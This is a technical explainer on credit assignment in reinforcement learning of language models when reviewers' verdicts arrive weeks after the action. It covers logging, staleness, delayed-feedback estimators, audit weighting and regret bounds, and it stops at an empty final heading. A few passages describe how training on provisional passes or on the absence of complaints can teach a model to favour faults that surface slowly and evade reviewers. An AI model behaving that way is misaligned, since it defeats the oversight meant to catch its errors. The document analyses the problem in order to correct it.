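# Credit assignment when oversight feedback arrives long after the action

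## Two delays: within a task and between training updates

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a person or a program scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make actions with good results more likely. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions earned the score. This is hard even when the score arrives immediately. When it comes from a reviewer or a real-world outcome weeks later, the model has kept training in the meantime, so the score applies to choices the current model might no longer make.

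Late feedback can involve two delays. The first is the gap, within a task, between a decision and its effect. The second is the amount of training that takes place between the task and the judgement. They cause different problems and need different remedies, so it helps to separate them before looking at any particular method.

### From a score to a change in the model

A model in training defines a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, including the task and any tool outputs, and the action is the text the model writes next. Researchers divide that text into actions of different sizes. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) counts each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action when the model reasons its way to a single answer. When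 the model works with tools over many turns, the action is its whole response at each turn.

A trajectory is the full record, in order, of the situations, actions and tool results in one attempt at a task. A reward is a number that scores what happened at a step, and the return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the attempt. Many language-model tasks have only one reward, at the end. The return is then the same from every step, so it gives little information about any particular step.

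In 1961, Marvin Minsky posed the problem of credit assignment, which is how to divide the credit for an outcome, such as a win or loss at chess, among the vast number of decisions that led to it. He considered giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit, but thought this would work only in special cases where the decisions are largely independent. He also described a program by Friedberg that tried to write programs of 64 instructions by strengthening individual instructions whenever the program containing them succeeded. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have.

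Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collect six later restatements of the credit assignment question and find that these agree with Minsky's informal notion of credit. They add that the precise mathematical nature of credit has had little discussion.

In practice, most algorithms work with a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than expected in that situation. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define it as a difference between two expected returns:

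A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the expected return from situation s if the policy acts as usual, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then acts as usual. Suppose 90% of the attempts that reach some situation end in sound work, but only 40% do when the model takes a certain shortcut there. If the reward is 1 for sound work and 0 for faulty work, the shortcut's advantage is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5.

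The policy gradient turns advantages into a change in the model:

g = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in the model's parameters that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The advantage sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. The sum runs over all the actions in a trajectory, and E is the average over trajectories that the policy itself produces. An update is one optimiser step in the resulting direction. It pushes each action's probability up in proportion to how much better than expected the action was, and down if it was worse. The formula works whether an action is a single token or a whole response, since the log-probability of a 200-token response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

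Nobody knows the true advantage of an action in a real task, so algorithms have to estimate it. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In GRPO's basic form, every token of an answer gets this number as its advantage.

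A late verdict causes problems for two terms in the formula. The advantage, A, is hard to estimate because a single number has to be converted into an advantage for each of many actions. The expectation, E, should average over trajectories from the current policy, but the verdict is about a trajectory from an earlier version.

### One task, three clocks

Suppose a model working on a software task makes 100 decisions of 200 tokens each, or 20,000 tokens in all. The result passes automatic tests the same day and receives a provisional reward, a quick but less reliable score used until a better one arrives. Training continues at 100 updates a day. After 21 days and 2,100 updates, a reviewer reports that the work is faulty. Decision 12 caused the fault, but the reviewer may not identify it.

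These figures are illustrative. Zhang puts the usual length of tool-using trajectories at 10 to 100 turns or more, and their size at 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A task with 100 decisions is therefore long but realistic, though 20,000 tokens is low for real systems.

The pace of 100 updates a day is slow. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports 10,400 updates in about 198 hours for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or roughly 1,260 a day. At that pace, 2,100 updates take 40 hours. The whole run lasted little more than eight days, so a verdict that took 21 days would have arrived almost two weeks after training had finished.

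Three clocks run between decision 12 and the verdict on it. They count actions, days and updates.

The within-task delay is the number of actions between a decision and the outcome it affects. For decision 12, the delay is 88 decisions, or 17,600 tokens, counting to the end of the task, where the reward attaches. Schulman and colleagues refer to this kind of delay when they describe credit assignment as a matter of the long gap between actions and their effect on rewards. The delay is a problem for the many algorithms that multiply a reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, for each step until the reward arrives. With a factor of 0.99 per decision, decision 12 receives 0.99⁸⁸ of the reward, or about 41%.

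It also increases variance, the random scatter of gradient estimates from one batch of trajectories to the next. Schulman and colleagues point out that variance grows with task length because the effect of each action is confounded with the effects of earlier and later ones. In the example, 99 decisions had nothing to do with the fault, but GRPO would give all 20,000 tokens the same advantage, even though only 200 of them belong to decision 12. Over many tasks, the undeserved blame tends to cancel out because sound decisions also appear in trajectories that end well. This averaging requires many verdicts, and slow, expensive verdicts are likely to be few.

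The 21-day delay affects none of this, because the exponent in the discount counts decisions. If the reviewer had found the fault after 21 minutes, decision 12 would still have received 41% of the verdict, and the other 99 decisions would still have shared the blame.

The reviewer's slowness causes staleness, which is the number of updates between the policy that acted (the behaviour policy) and the policy in training when the verdict arrives (the current policy). Ordinary training already tolerates a little staleness. To save time, DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 answers at once and split them into 16 batches with one update each, so the last batch trained a policy 15 updates newer than the one that had written the answers. In the example, the gap is 2,100 updates, or 140 times as large.

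An old trajectory can be a poor guide because the policy has changed since it was recorded. The current policy may rarely reach the situation in which decision 12 arose, or may no longer make that choice. It may also make the choice more often than before, because the provisional pass rewarded it. More subtly, the advantage of decision 12 may itself have changed, since Q and V both depend on how the policy usually behaves afterward. If the current policy habitually rechecks its early work at around decision 60, it would catch and repair the fault, and the same decision 12 would do almost no harm. The old verdict is still accurate about what followed from decision 12 under the old policy, but it is weaker evidence about what would follow under the current one.

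Learning from actions that another policy chose is called off-policy learning. The standard correction is the importance ratio, which is an action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy, the one that chose the action. The ratio needs a separate discussion.

Calendar delay, the time between the end of a task and its verdict, does not enter the policy gradient. If the engineers stopped training for the whole 21 days and resumed when the verdict came, staleness would be zero and the update would be exactly the one an instant verdict would have produced. Three weeks of idle machines would still be a serious loss. If training instead continues at the pace of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a verdict that takes only 40 hours is as stale as the 21-day verdict in the example.

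Calendar time therefore matters because of the updates made during the delay and the verdicts still missing. Missing verdicts can distort training. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the team at first discarded every example in which the model had made an invalid tool call. Training then favoured invalid calls on tasks that Composer was likely to fail, because those calls avoided a negative reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

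The same mechanism applies when verdicts arrive late, although that episode involved no long wait. If engineers drop every task whose verdict is still outstanding, or let the provisional pass stand, training penalises the policy only for faults that surface quickly. Training should therefore favour faults that surface slowly, which is worse than inefficiency for anyone who hopes to use reinforcement learning to make a model trustworthy.

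### Why verdicts come late

Some flaws show only in use. Jackson and colleagues judge Composer partly by whether its edits persist in the user's codebase, which can't be determined on the day the edits are made. Other feedback is late because the evaluation itself takes time. Raj (2026), in *Retroactive Advantage Correction*, lists the usual causes in reinforcement learning from human feedback: programs that check code by running it, large judge models that run more slowly than the quick scorer used alongside them, and human reviewers who work through a queue of difficult cases. Feedback can also depend on an outcome that has not happened yet, such as the event that a forecast is about.

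The feedback delays in the systems these researchers describe are short. Raj describes human review that returns within minutes, by which time the policy has already changed, and Composer's users typically react within an hour of an edit. Such delays are much easier to handle than three weeks, and the experiments also test short delays. Raj measures delay in updates, which is the right unit for staleness, and tests delays of one to five updates in one set of simulations and an average of 25 in another. It is unclear whether a method that can handle a delay of 25 updates could also handle one of 2,100.

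Delays may grow. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work for longer in the background, with users returning only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but "crisper", because the user would be judging a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Late oversight in general offers this tradeoff of fewer but more valuable verdicts. Cursor, by contrast, can currently ship a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, partly to keep the model in training the same, or almost the same, as the model that produced the data. At that rate, a verdict that took 21 days would arrive about a hundred versions late.

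Long tasks and late feedback often occur together, as in the running example, but either can occur without the other. In the forecasting environment of *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent may make a single web search before it gives a probability for an event the next day. The system looks up the outcome 24 and a half hours later, so nearly all the delay comes after the task. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) uses a simulated wholesale business in which an agent can make up to 60 tool calls on each of 90 mornings before it receives one grade. The delay within the task is long, but there is little calendar delay because the 90 days pass only inside the simulator.

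A better way of dividing a verdict among decisions would help a great deal with the simulated business but hardly at all with the forecasts. Correcting for changes in the policy since it acted would do little for the simulated business, because the grade arrives as soon as the simulation ends, however many decisions it covers. The faulty software task needs both methods, as well as a record kept from the time of the task to apply them to.

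## Recording the action and matching the verdict to it

By the time the reviewer reports the fault, the model has gone through 2,100 updates, other people have edited the files it read, and the software that ran it may have been upgraded. The model can learn from decision 12 only if the engineers recorded it properly at the time. Most of the record is easy to keep but hard or impossible to reconstruct later.

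| What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact context of each decision, including tool results | Nobody can compute the action's probability in the situation where the model took it |
| The sampled tokens, as token numbers | Splitting the text into tokens again can give a different sequence |
| Each token's log-probability under the behaviour policy | The importance ratio has no denominator |
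| The model version behind each token | Staleness is unknown, and so are the weights needed to recompute a lost probability |
| Sampling settings | The logged probabilities may differ from those that produced the tokens |
| The other answers in the group | GRPO has no average to compare the answer with |
| The provisional reward | Nobody knows how much credit the action has already received |
| A link from each output to its trajectory | A fault report leads to no particular trajectory |

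The policy gradient depends on each action's probability in its situation, so the log has to contain the situation as the model saw it. For decision 12, that means the task, the earlier responses and every file and test result up to that point. Running the tools again would not recover this, because the files have changed. In forecasting, rerunning them would be worse, because a web search repeated after the event could return the answer. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having models forecast from "causally masked information", which leaves out anything from after the forecast date, and scoring them once the events resolve. Logging the original search results prevents the same leak without masking.

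The log needs token numbers as well as text because most text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might write "unsafe" as "un" and "safe", while the tokenizer encodes the finished word as a single token. A trainer working from the text alone would then compute the probability of an action the model never took. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists this, along with sampling settings, among the ways sampling and training can differ. Top-p sampling, for example, drops the least likely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the remaining tokens hold 90% of the probability, a token to which the model gives 0.45 is sampled with probability 0.5, so the log should contain 0.5 rather than 0.45.

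One version number per trajectory may not be enough, because a long task can continue through several updates. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, record a version and a log-probability for every token. They define a trajectory's staleness as the average over its tokens, and separate the updates made during generation from those made while the finished trajectory waits for training. If the software task took two hours at 100 updates a day, at most about eight updates would happen during generation and 2,100 during the wait for the reviewer. Their system rejects the stalest trajectories when too many are waiting. This makes sense when rewards are immediate, but with late verdicts it would first discard the trajectories whose verdicts took longest to arrive.

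Late verdicts complicate GRPO's group average. If a reviewer examines only one answer out of eight, the average combines one late verdict with seven provisional rewards that were set by a different standard. Reviewing all eight multiplies the work, and a real-world outcome may be available for only one, because a customer's codebase receives only one answer. In that case, training needs some other estimate of the expected reward.

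The log should include the provisional reward the policy received, because it has already affected training and anyone who wants to correct that effect later has to know what the reward was.

### Why a recomputed probability comes out different

If a system saves only the tokens and the model version, the log-probabilities it recomputes when the verdict arrives may differ from the original ones. Most systems generate text with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the trainer, and the two give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic), in the order in which they add numbers, and in numerical precision. The order can change the sum because the hardware rounds after each addition.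 *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports cases in which the two programs give the highest probability to different tokens.

Li, Zhou and Lan measured the gap on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. When the engine worked at 16-bit precision, the gap was below 0.001 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token, and a difference of 0.001 nats changes a probability by about 0.1%. With an 8-bit engine, the gap was about 0.02 nats per token. Over a long response this added up to 8.9 nats, which changes the probability of the whole response by a factor of more than 7,000. After 40 training steps with the 8-bit engine and no correction, the smaller model reached 26.4% accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle, compared with 46.5% for ordinary on-policy training. Simple corrections recovered most or all of the lost accuracy.

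That gap stays roughly constant during training, whereas the gap due to staleness grows with every update. Because they behave differently, it is useful to be able to tell them apart. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, write the importance ratio as a product:

π_now / μ_old = (π_old / μ_old) × (π_now / π_old)

Here μ_old is the probability the engine gave the token when the model acted, π_old is the trainer's probability for the same weights, and π_now is its probability under the current weights. The ratio π_old / μ_old measures numerical error, and π_now / π_old measures how far the policy has moved. If nobody computed π_old at the time and the old weights are gone, the two effects cannot be separated.

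Guan and colleagues tested how much this matters when versions are at most three apart. On one set of simulated service tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 28.9% when trained with exact old values and 19.8% when trained with values from a newer version. The difference was much smaller on a set of retail support tasks, at 66.2% and 64.0%. They obtained the exact values from snapshots of old weights, which took 40 gigabytes of memory for the 4-billion-parameter model.

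Snapshots would be impractical for the software task, because a 16-bit copy of such a model for each of 2,100 updates would fill nearly 17 terabytes. Storage falls to 160 kilobytes if the trainer computes its log-probabilities on the day of the action, while it still has the right weights, and two 4-byte numbers are saved for each of 20,000 tokens. Guan and colleagues describe a scheme of this kind, in which generation pauses before each update so that the trainer can process the unfinished trajectories. This avoids storing old weights, but the pauses slow the system down.

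What engineers log also limits which corrections they can apply later. The method Li, Zhou and Lan propose uses the engine's log-probabilities for the 128 most likely tokens at every position, or about 2.6 million numbers for the software task. Engineers who saved only the sampled token's log-probability could not apply the method when the verdict came.

### FutureWorld: a complete cycle with a one-day delay

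FutureWorld, the forecasting environment that Han and colleagues built, stores actions one evening and trains on their outcomes the next. Each day it collects events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a certain date will be between 84 and 85°F. Filters remove unverifiable, trivial or unsafe questions, leaving about 2,050. The system then selects 500 of these, spread across domains.

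At 20:00, the agent makes four separate attempts at each question. The system stores the question, the time, every search with its results, and the final probability. It also stores the source's web address and the expected time of the outcome, so a program written for that source can look up what happened. If the returned information does not reliably match the question, the question counts as unresolved.

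The lookup takes place at 20:30 the next day. Each stored trajectory then receives the reward

r = −(p̂ − z)²

where p̂ is the forecast probability and z is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A response without a valid probability receives −1, the worst possible score. If the true chance of the event is p, the expected reward is −(p̂ − p)² − p(1 − p), which is highest when p̂ = p. The best policy is therefore to give the true probability, although any single outcome is noisy evidence of quality. A correct forecast of 0.9 earns −0.01 nine times out of ten and −0.81 the tenth time.

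GRPO then compares the four attempts. Suppose the forecasts were 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 and the event happened. The rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.16 and −0.64, with an average of −0.225, so the update favours the three higher forecasts and penalises the forecast of 0.2. All four attempts get their outcome at the same time, which avoids half-reviewed groups. The search results remain in the context, but the update skips their tokens because the model did not write them.

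Han and colleagues trained three models of roughly 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters for eight days, then tested each day's checkpoint on the same new questions. Accuracy generally rose over successive checkpoints, while average squared error and calibration error fell. After eight days, the models beat their untrained versions in most domains. In a four-day experiment with the smallest model, more questions per day generally gave better results. These results are good evidence that training on stored trajectories works after a one-day delay. However, some of the improvement may have little to do with forecasting. On a related benchmark, the smallest model scored zero before training because most of its answers broke the required format.

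The schedule keeps staleness low. If the newest checkpoint makes each evening's forecasts, only one training run happens between a forecast and the run that uses it. Roughly 322 questions a day get an outcome in time, and the batch size is 32, so a run has about 10 updates if the batch size counts questions, or 40 if it counts individual forecasts. Staleness is therefore 10 or 40 updates at the start of a run and nearly twice that at the end. If outcomes took 21 days and training continued at the same pace, staleness would start at about 210 or 840 updates. FutureWorld's definition of a stored trajectory includes neither log-probabilities nor a model version. That omission probably does little harm after a day, but it would matter much more after three weeks.

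Even a one-day delay leaves many verdicts missing. Over five days, an average of 35.65% of questions had no outcome at the scheduled time, because websites published late or events were cancelled or postponed. Waiting another evening reduced this to 20%. FutureWorld discards the unresolved questions, about 178 a day, each with four forecasts. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes computation and possibly useful feedback, and leave longer delays to future work.

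Discarding is fairly safe in this setting because an outcome's lateness usually depends on the website's schedule, not the quality of the forecast. It can still introduce bias. For instance, if cancelled events always drop out, the agent never learns to allow for cancellation. The risk of bias is much greater with software, where the arrival of a verdict depends on whether the work is faulty.

### No fault found yet

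A bug report proves that software is faulty, but no comparable event proves that it is correct, so if nobody has complained by day 21, the work may be sound or may have a fault that nobody has found yet.

Online advertisers have the same difficulty with purchases. A user who sees an advertisement may buy the product up to a month later, so the absence of a purchase today doesn't mean there will never be one. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, addressed this by adding a model of the delay to the usual model of whether the user will buy. If more time has passed than the predicted delay, the method treats the user as someone who will not buy. If it is too early to tell, it leaves the case out. As Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, explain, Chapelle assumes that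 delays follow an exponential distribution:

P(d) = λ e^(−λd)

Here d is the delay and 1/λ is its average, which can vary from case to case. The same model works for faults. If a share p of outputs is faulty, the probability that a fault is still undiscovered after t days is e^(−λt), and Bayes' rule gives

P(faulty | no complaint by day t) = p e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p e^(−λt))

Suppose 10% of outputs are faulty and users take 30 days on average to discover a fault. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 have faults, and users find about 50 of these by day 21. The other 50 are among the 950 outputs without a complaint, so an output without a complaint still has about a 5.2% chance of being faulty. That chance does not fall below 1% until about day 72.

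Counting silence as success would make the fault rate look like 5% instead of 10%. This error hides slow-surfacing faults the most, so it can change which behaviour looks best, whereas an error that affected all work equally would only weaken the training signal. Suppose the model can do a task using two methods, each with a 10% fault rate, and users take five days on average to discover a fault from the first method and 90 days to discover one from the second. By day 21, users have complained about 9.8% of the outputs from the first method and only 2.1% of those from the second.

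A delay model can correct for this if it has the right λ for each method. An output without a complaint then has a 0.2% chance of a fault where discovery is quick and an 8.1% chance where it is slow. The hard part is getting λ right, and real delays may not be exponential. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) estimates the distribution of delays without assuming any particular shape.

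Ktena and colleagues, who worked on advertising at Twitter, handled late clicks without a separate delay model. Their system records every advertisement as unclicked at first and adds a second copy, marked as clicked, if the user clicks later. With a true click rate of 10%, 1,000 advertisements produce 1,100 records, of which 100 are clicks, so the apparent rate is 9.1%. Because the source of this error is known, weighting the records can correct it. In live tests, revenue per thousand requests was 55% higher with their best methods than with uncorrected training. The equivalent for oversight would be to train on a provisional pass and correct it when a complaint arrives.

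These methods come from a setting that is easier in two respects. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) points out that they often assume the pattern of delays stays the same between training and use. Shoppers may break that assumption during a sale, but not in response to the estimator. A policy in training might, because any reward for a lack of complaints favours faults that take longer to find, and a λ estimated from last month's policy would then be too high. An advertiser can also safely treat a purchase that never appears as no purchase, whereas some faults exist but are never discovered, and complaints alone can't show how many.

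### Verdicts that reach only audited cases

Audits can find such faults because reviewers examine work whether or not anyone has complained. But reviewers can't check everything, and they usually look where they expect trouble, so the cases they audit aren't representative of the rest.

Suppose a system flags 100 out of 1,000 outputs as risky. Reviewers audit half of the flagged outputs and 5% of the other 900. The flagged outputs contain 40 faults and the others contain 60. On average, the audits cover 50 flagged outputs with 20 faults and 45 unflagged outputs with 3 faults. The fault rate in the audited sample is 24%, although the true rate is 10%.

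The standard remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which Ktena and colleagues describe as weighting each observation by the inverse of its sampling probability. Each audited output from the flagged group counts twice, and each from the unflagged group counts 20 times. The estimated number of faults is 20 × 2 + 3 × 20 = 100, or 10% of all outputs. In training, an audited trajectory's term in the policy gradient is weighted by 1/q, where q is its chance of an audit, and an unaudited trajectory contributes nothing. Since the term appears with probability q and weight 1/q, its average is the same as if reviewers had audited everything.

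This works only if every output has some chance of an audit. If reviewers never look at a category they trust, no weight can recover its faults. The system also has to log q when it decides whether to audit, and base that decision only on information that went into q. An audit lottery meets these conditions by design, but user complaints don't, because nobody knows the probability that a user will notice a particular fault.

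Small audit probabilities make the estimates noisy. One extra fault found among the unflagged outputs raises the estimated fault rate for all 1,000 by two percentage points at a 5% audit rate, and by 20 points at 0.5%. A minimum audit rate limits the weights. With GRPO, the simplest approach is to draw the lottery once for each group, so that every answer in the group has the same weight and reviewers judge them all by the same standard.

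A small random audit can also test the delay model. In the example with a 30-day average delay, the model predicts that 5.2% of outputs with no complaint by day 21 are faulty. If auditors find faults in 8% of them, faults are more common than the model assumes, take longer to surface, or in some cases never surface.

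## Waiting for the verdict or training on without it

When the software task ends, its record is in storage and its verdict is 21 days away. The engineers can hold the policy fixed until the verdict arrives. They can train on other tasks with quick, reliable rewards and add the verdict when it comes. Or they can train on the provisional pass immediately and correct it later.

| Choice | Time lost | Error in the meantime | Staleness of the verdict |
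|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the policy fixed | 21 days for each round of data | None, but no improvement either | None at the start of a round |
| Train on other tasks and add the verdict later | None | The policy learns nothing from the waiting tasks | 2,100 updates |
| Train on the provisional reward and correct it later | None | Training rewards any fault that the quick tests miss | 2,100 updates |

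### Holding the policy fixed

Waiting works well when feedback is quick. Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. The team waits for this data so that every update uses the current policy's own actions. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

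Jackson and colleagues give a further reason for waiting out Composer's five-hour cycle: off-policy training would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. In a live comparison, their method raised the share of edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

DeepSeek-AI made 16 updates from each batch of answers, so its 10,400 updates took 650 batches. If each batch had needed a 21-day wait for verdicts, the run would have lasted about 37 years. Collecting more verdicts during each wait would make the gradient estimates less noisy, but one large batch can't replace hundreds of small steps, because a gradient gives the best direction only near the current policy.

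### What delay costs in theory

Theorists measure the cost of delay by regret, which is the reward a learner loses by not using the best fixed policy from the start:

Rₙ = max over π of Σₜ rₜ(π) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ)

The first sum is what the best single policy would have earned over n rounds, and the second is what the learner earned. If the best policy would have completed 900 of 1,000 tasks soundly and the learner completed 820, its regret is 80. A good algorithm's regret often grows like √n, so its average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

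Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the effect of delay depends on where the rewards come from. If each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution, delay adds to regret. If the rewards may change arbitrarily, as though an adversary chose them, delay multiplies it. Their bounds on expected regret are, in slightly simplified form:

Fixed distribution: R_delayed(n) ≤ R(n) + Σᵢ Δᵢ Gᵢ

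Adversarial: R_delayed(n) ≤ (G + 1) · R(n / (G + 1))

R(n) is the regret bound without delay, and G is the largest number of verdicts outstanding at any time. Gᵢ is the same maximum, counting only verdicts on action i, and Δᵢ is how far that action's average reward falls short of the best action's.

The difference comes from how the two algorithms work. When the distribution is fixed, an old verdict on an action is as informative as a new one. The learner can therefore keep a queue of verdicts for each action, and delay affects only the choices it makes while the queue is empty. When rewards may change, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of an ordinary algorithm and let each copy act again only after its last verdict has arrived. Each copy therefore learns as if there were no delay, but from only a fraction of the data. In the running example, with one copy for each update, this would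 require 2,101 copies of the model.

Delay can raise regret much more when losses are adversarial than when they come from a fixed distribution. *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (Shamir and Szlak, 2017) gives regret rates for a common class of problems as √T + τ for a fixed distribution and √(τT) for adversarial losses, with T rounds and a delay of τ. Ignoring constants, a delay of 10,000 over 100 million rounds would raise regret from about 10,000 to 20,000 in the fixed case and to 1,000,000 in the adversarial case.

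The additive result of Joulani and colleagues applies to the fixed case and assumes that the delay is independent of the outcome. Oversight may meet the first condition, since a reviewer with a consistent standard would give the same work the same verdict on any day. But bug reports break the second, because only faulty work produces them, so an engineer who relies on them can't count on the milder rate.

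Shuffling the tasks helps when the trouble comes from an unlucky order. Shamir and Szlak show that if the learner can shuffle within blocks of M rounds, where M is at least the delay τ, regret over T rounds falls to about √(T(τ²/M + 1)). With a delay of 10,000 rounds and blocks of a million, the delay multiplies regret by about 10 instead of 100. Training teams can often shuffle this way because they usually have many tasks ready in advance.

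These results treat each round as a single decision. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) studies tasks with many decisions, which theorists call episodes. For K episodes with total delay D, it proves regret of order √(K + D) and a nearly matching lower bound. Its result for adversarial rewards requires the learner eventually to see what reward every action would have earned in every situation. *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* (Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same rate for a learner that sees only the rewards on the path it took, which is closer to what a reviewer can provide.

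Suppose every verdict comes 10,000 episodes late. Then D = 10,000K, and

√(K + D) = √(10,001 K) ≈ 100 √K

Constants aside, the regret is about 100 times as large as without delay. Reaching the same average loss per episode would take 10,000 times as many episodes. In the software example, the verdict is 2,100 updates late. If each update used 512 trajectories, as DeepSeek-AI's did, the delay would be about 1.1 million episodes, and the regret would be about 1,000 times as large as without delay.

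Because D is a sum, a few very late verdicts do little harm. If 1% of verdicts took 10,000 episodes and the rest were immediate, D would be 100K and the factor would be about 10. Lancewicki and colleagues point out that parallel copies that take turns in a fixed rotation lack this advantage, because the longest delay determines the number of copies. Joulani and colleagues add a copy only when all the others are waiting for verdicts, so their version would need only about 100 copies here if the late verdicts were evenly spread. A team therefore gains a lot by speeding up most of its reviews, even if it can't speed up the slowest.

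The bounds are also relevant to whether to freeze the policy. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that has to estimate how good its own policy is. For one class of problems with an unlimited number of situations, the best efficient earlier method froze the policy for about √K episodes at a time to collect clean data, and its regret grew like K^(3/4). Kulkarni and colleagues let the policy change after every episode and use later episodes to evaluate each version, as if its feedback were late. Their method's regret grows like √K. Over 100 million episodes, again ignoring constants, K^(3/4) is 1,000,000 and √K is 10,000.

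Because the later episodes come from other policies, their method uses rejection sampling. It keeps or discards each later trajectory at random, with a probability based on how likely the earlier policy was to take the same actions. The trajectories it keeps have the same distribution as those the earlier policy would have produced. This works only while the policies stay close, so the algorithm limits how much the policy changes per episode. Under that condition, training on is more efficient than freezing the policy, but 2,100 ordinary updates may well move the policies too far apart.

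### Delay-adapted policy optimization

*Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Sotnikov, 2023) gives a simple rule for using a verdict when it arrives, which the √(K + D) rate does not provide. The algorithm keeps training during the delay, then gives a late result less weight if the policy has since come to favour the action being judged.

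The algorithm works with costs instead of rewards. When the result of an old episode arrives, it estimates the cost of each action a that the episode took in a situation s:

Q̂(s, a) = r · L / (q(s) · π_old(a | s) + γ)

r = π_old(a | s) / max(π_old(a | s), π_new(a | s))

L is the total loss from that step to the end, q(s) is the old policy's probability of reaching s, and γ is a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. The estimate is zero for actions not taken in the episode. The algorithm adds up these estimates over all the results it has received, subtracts a bonus for exploration, and makes each action exponentially less likely as its total grows.

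Without r, this is the standard estimator for immediate feedback. Suppose the policy always reaches s, takes a certain action there one time in ten, and incurs a loss of 1 when it does. Ignoring γ, the estimate is 10 on that one occasion and 0 on the other nine, so it averages to the correct value, 1. But an estimate of 10 based on one rare event is noisy, and the noise does more damage if the policy has changed by the time the result arrives and now takes the action often. Lancewicki and colleagues note that in tasks with many steps, the ratio of new to old probability can grow exponentially with the delay.

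The factor r limits this noise. If the action's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4, r is 0.25 and the estimate falls from 10 to 2.5. If the probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, r is 1 and the estimate doesn't change. The factor also introduces bias, because the estimate in the first example now averages 0.25 instead of 1. Lancewicki and colleagues prove that the distance the policy moves during the delay limits the total bias, and that this movement adds a similar amount to the learner's regret anyway. The delay term in their regret bound is H³√D, where H is the number of decisions per episode. This term does not depend on the number of situations or actions.

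This bias is awkward for oversight because it reduces the weight of a late verdict on a mistake that training has made more common. For example, if the provisional pass raised the probability of the faulty choice at decision 12 from 0.1 to 0.4, the late verdict would count at only a quarter of its full weight.

Lancewicki and colleagues also built the rule into proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. In this version, the weight on an old action at the start of an update is

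π_now / max(π_old, π_now) = min(1, π_now / π_old)

which is the importance ratio with a cap of 1. The exact ratio for the faulty choice would be 4 and the cap reduces it to 1, so the verdict again gets a quarter of its full weight.

They tested this on eight simulated control tasks, with feedback arriving 100,000 time steps late in runs of 5 million. Their method beat a version of PPO that used the plain importance ratio on at least four tasks and roughly matched it on the others, apart from one very noisy task. PPO that ignored the delay kept swinging between high and low reward. A delay of 10,000 steps seemed to make little difference to learning. These results are encouraging, but the longest delay was only 2% of the run, whereas a delay of 2,100 updates would be 20% of a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

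### Where the assumptions fail for large models

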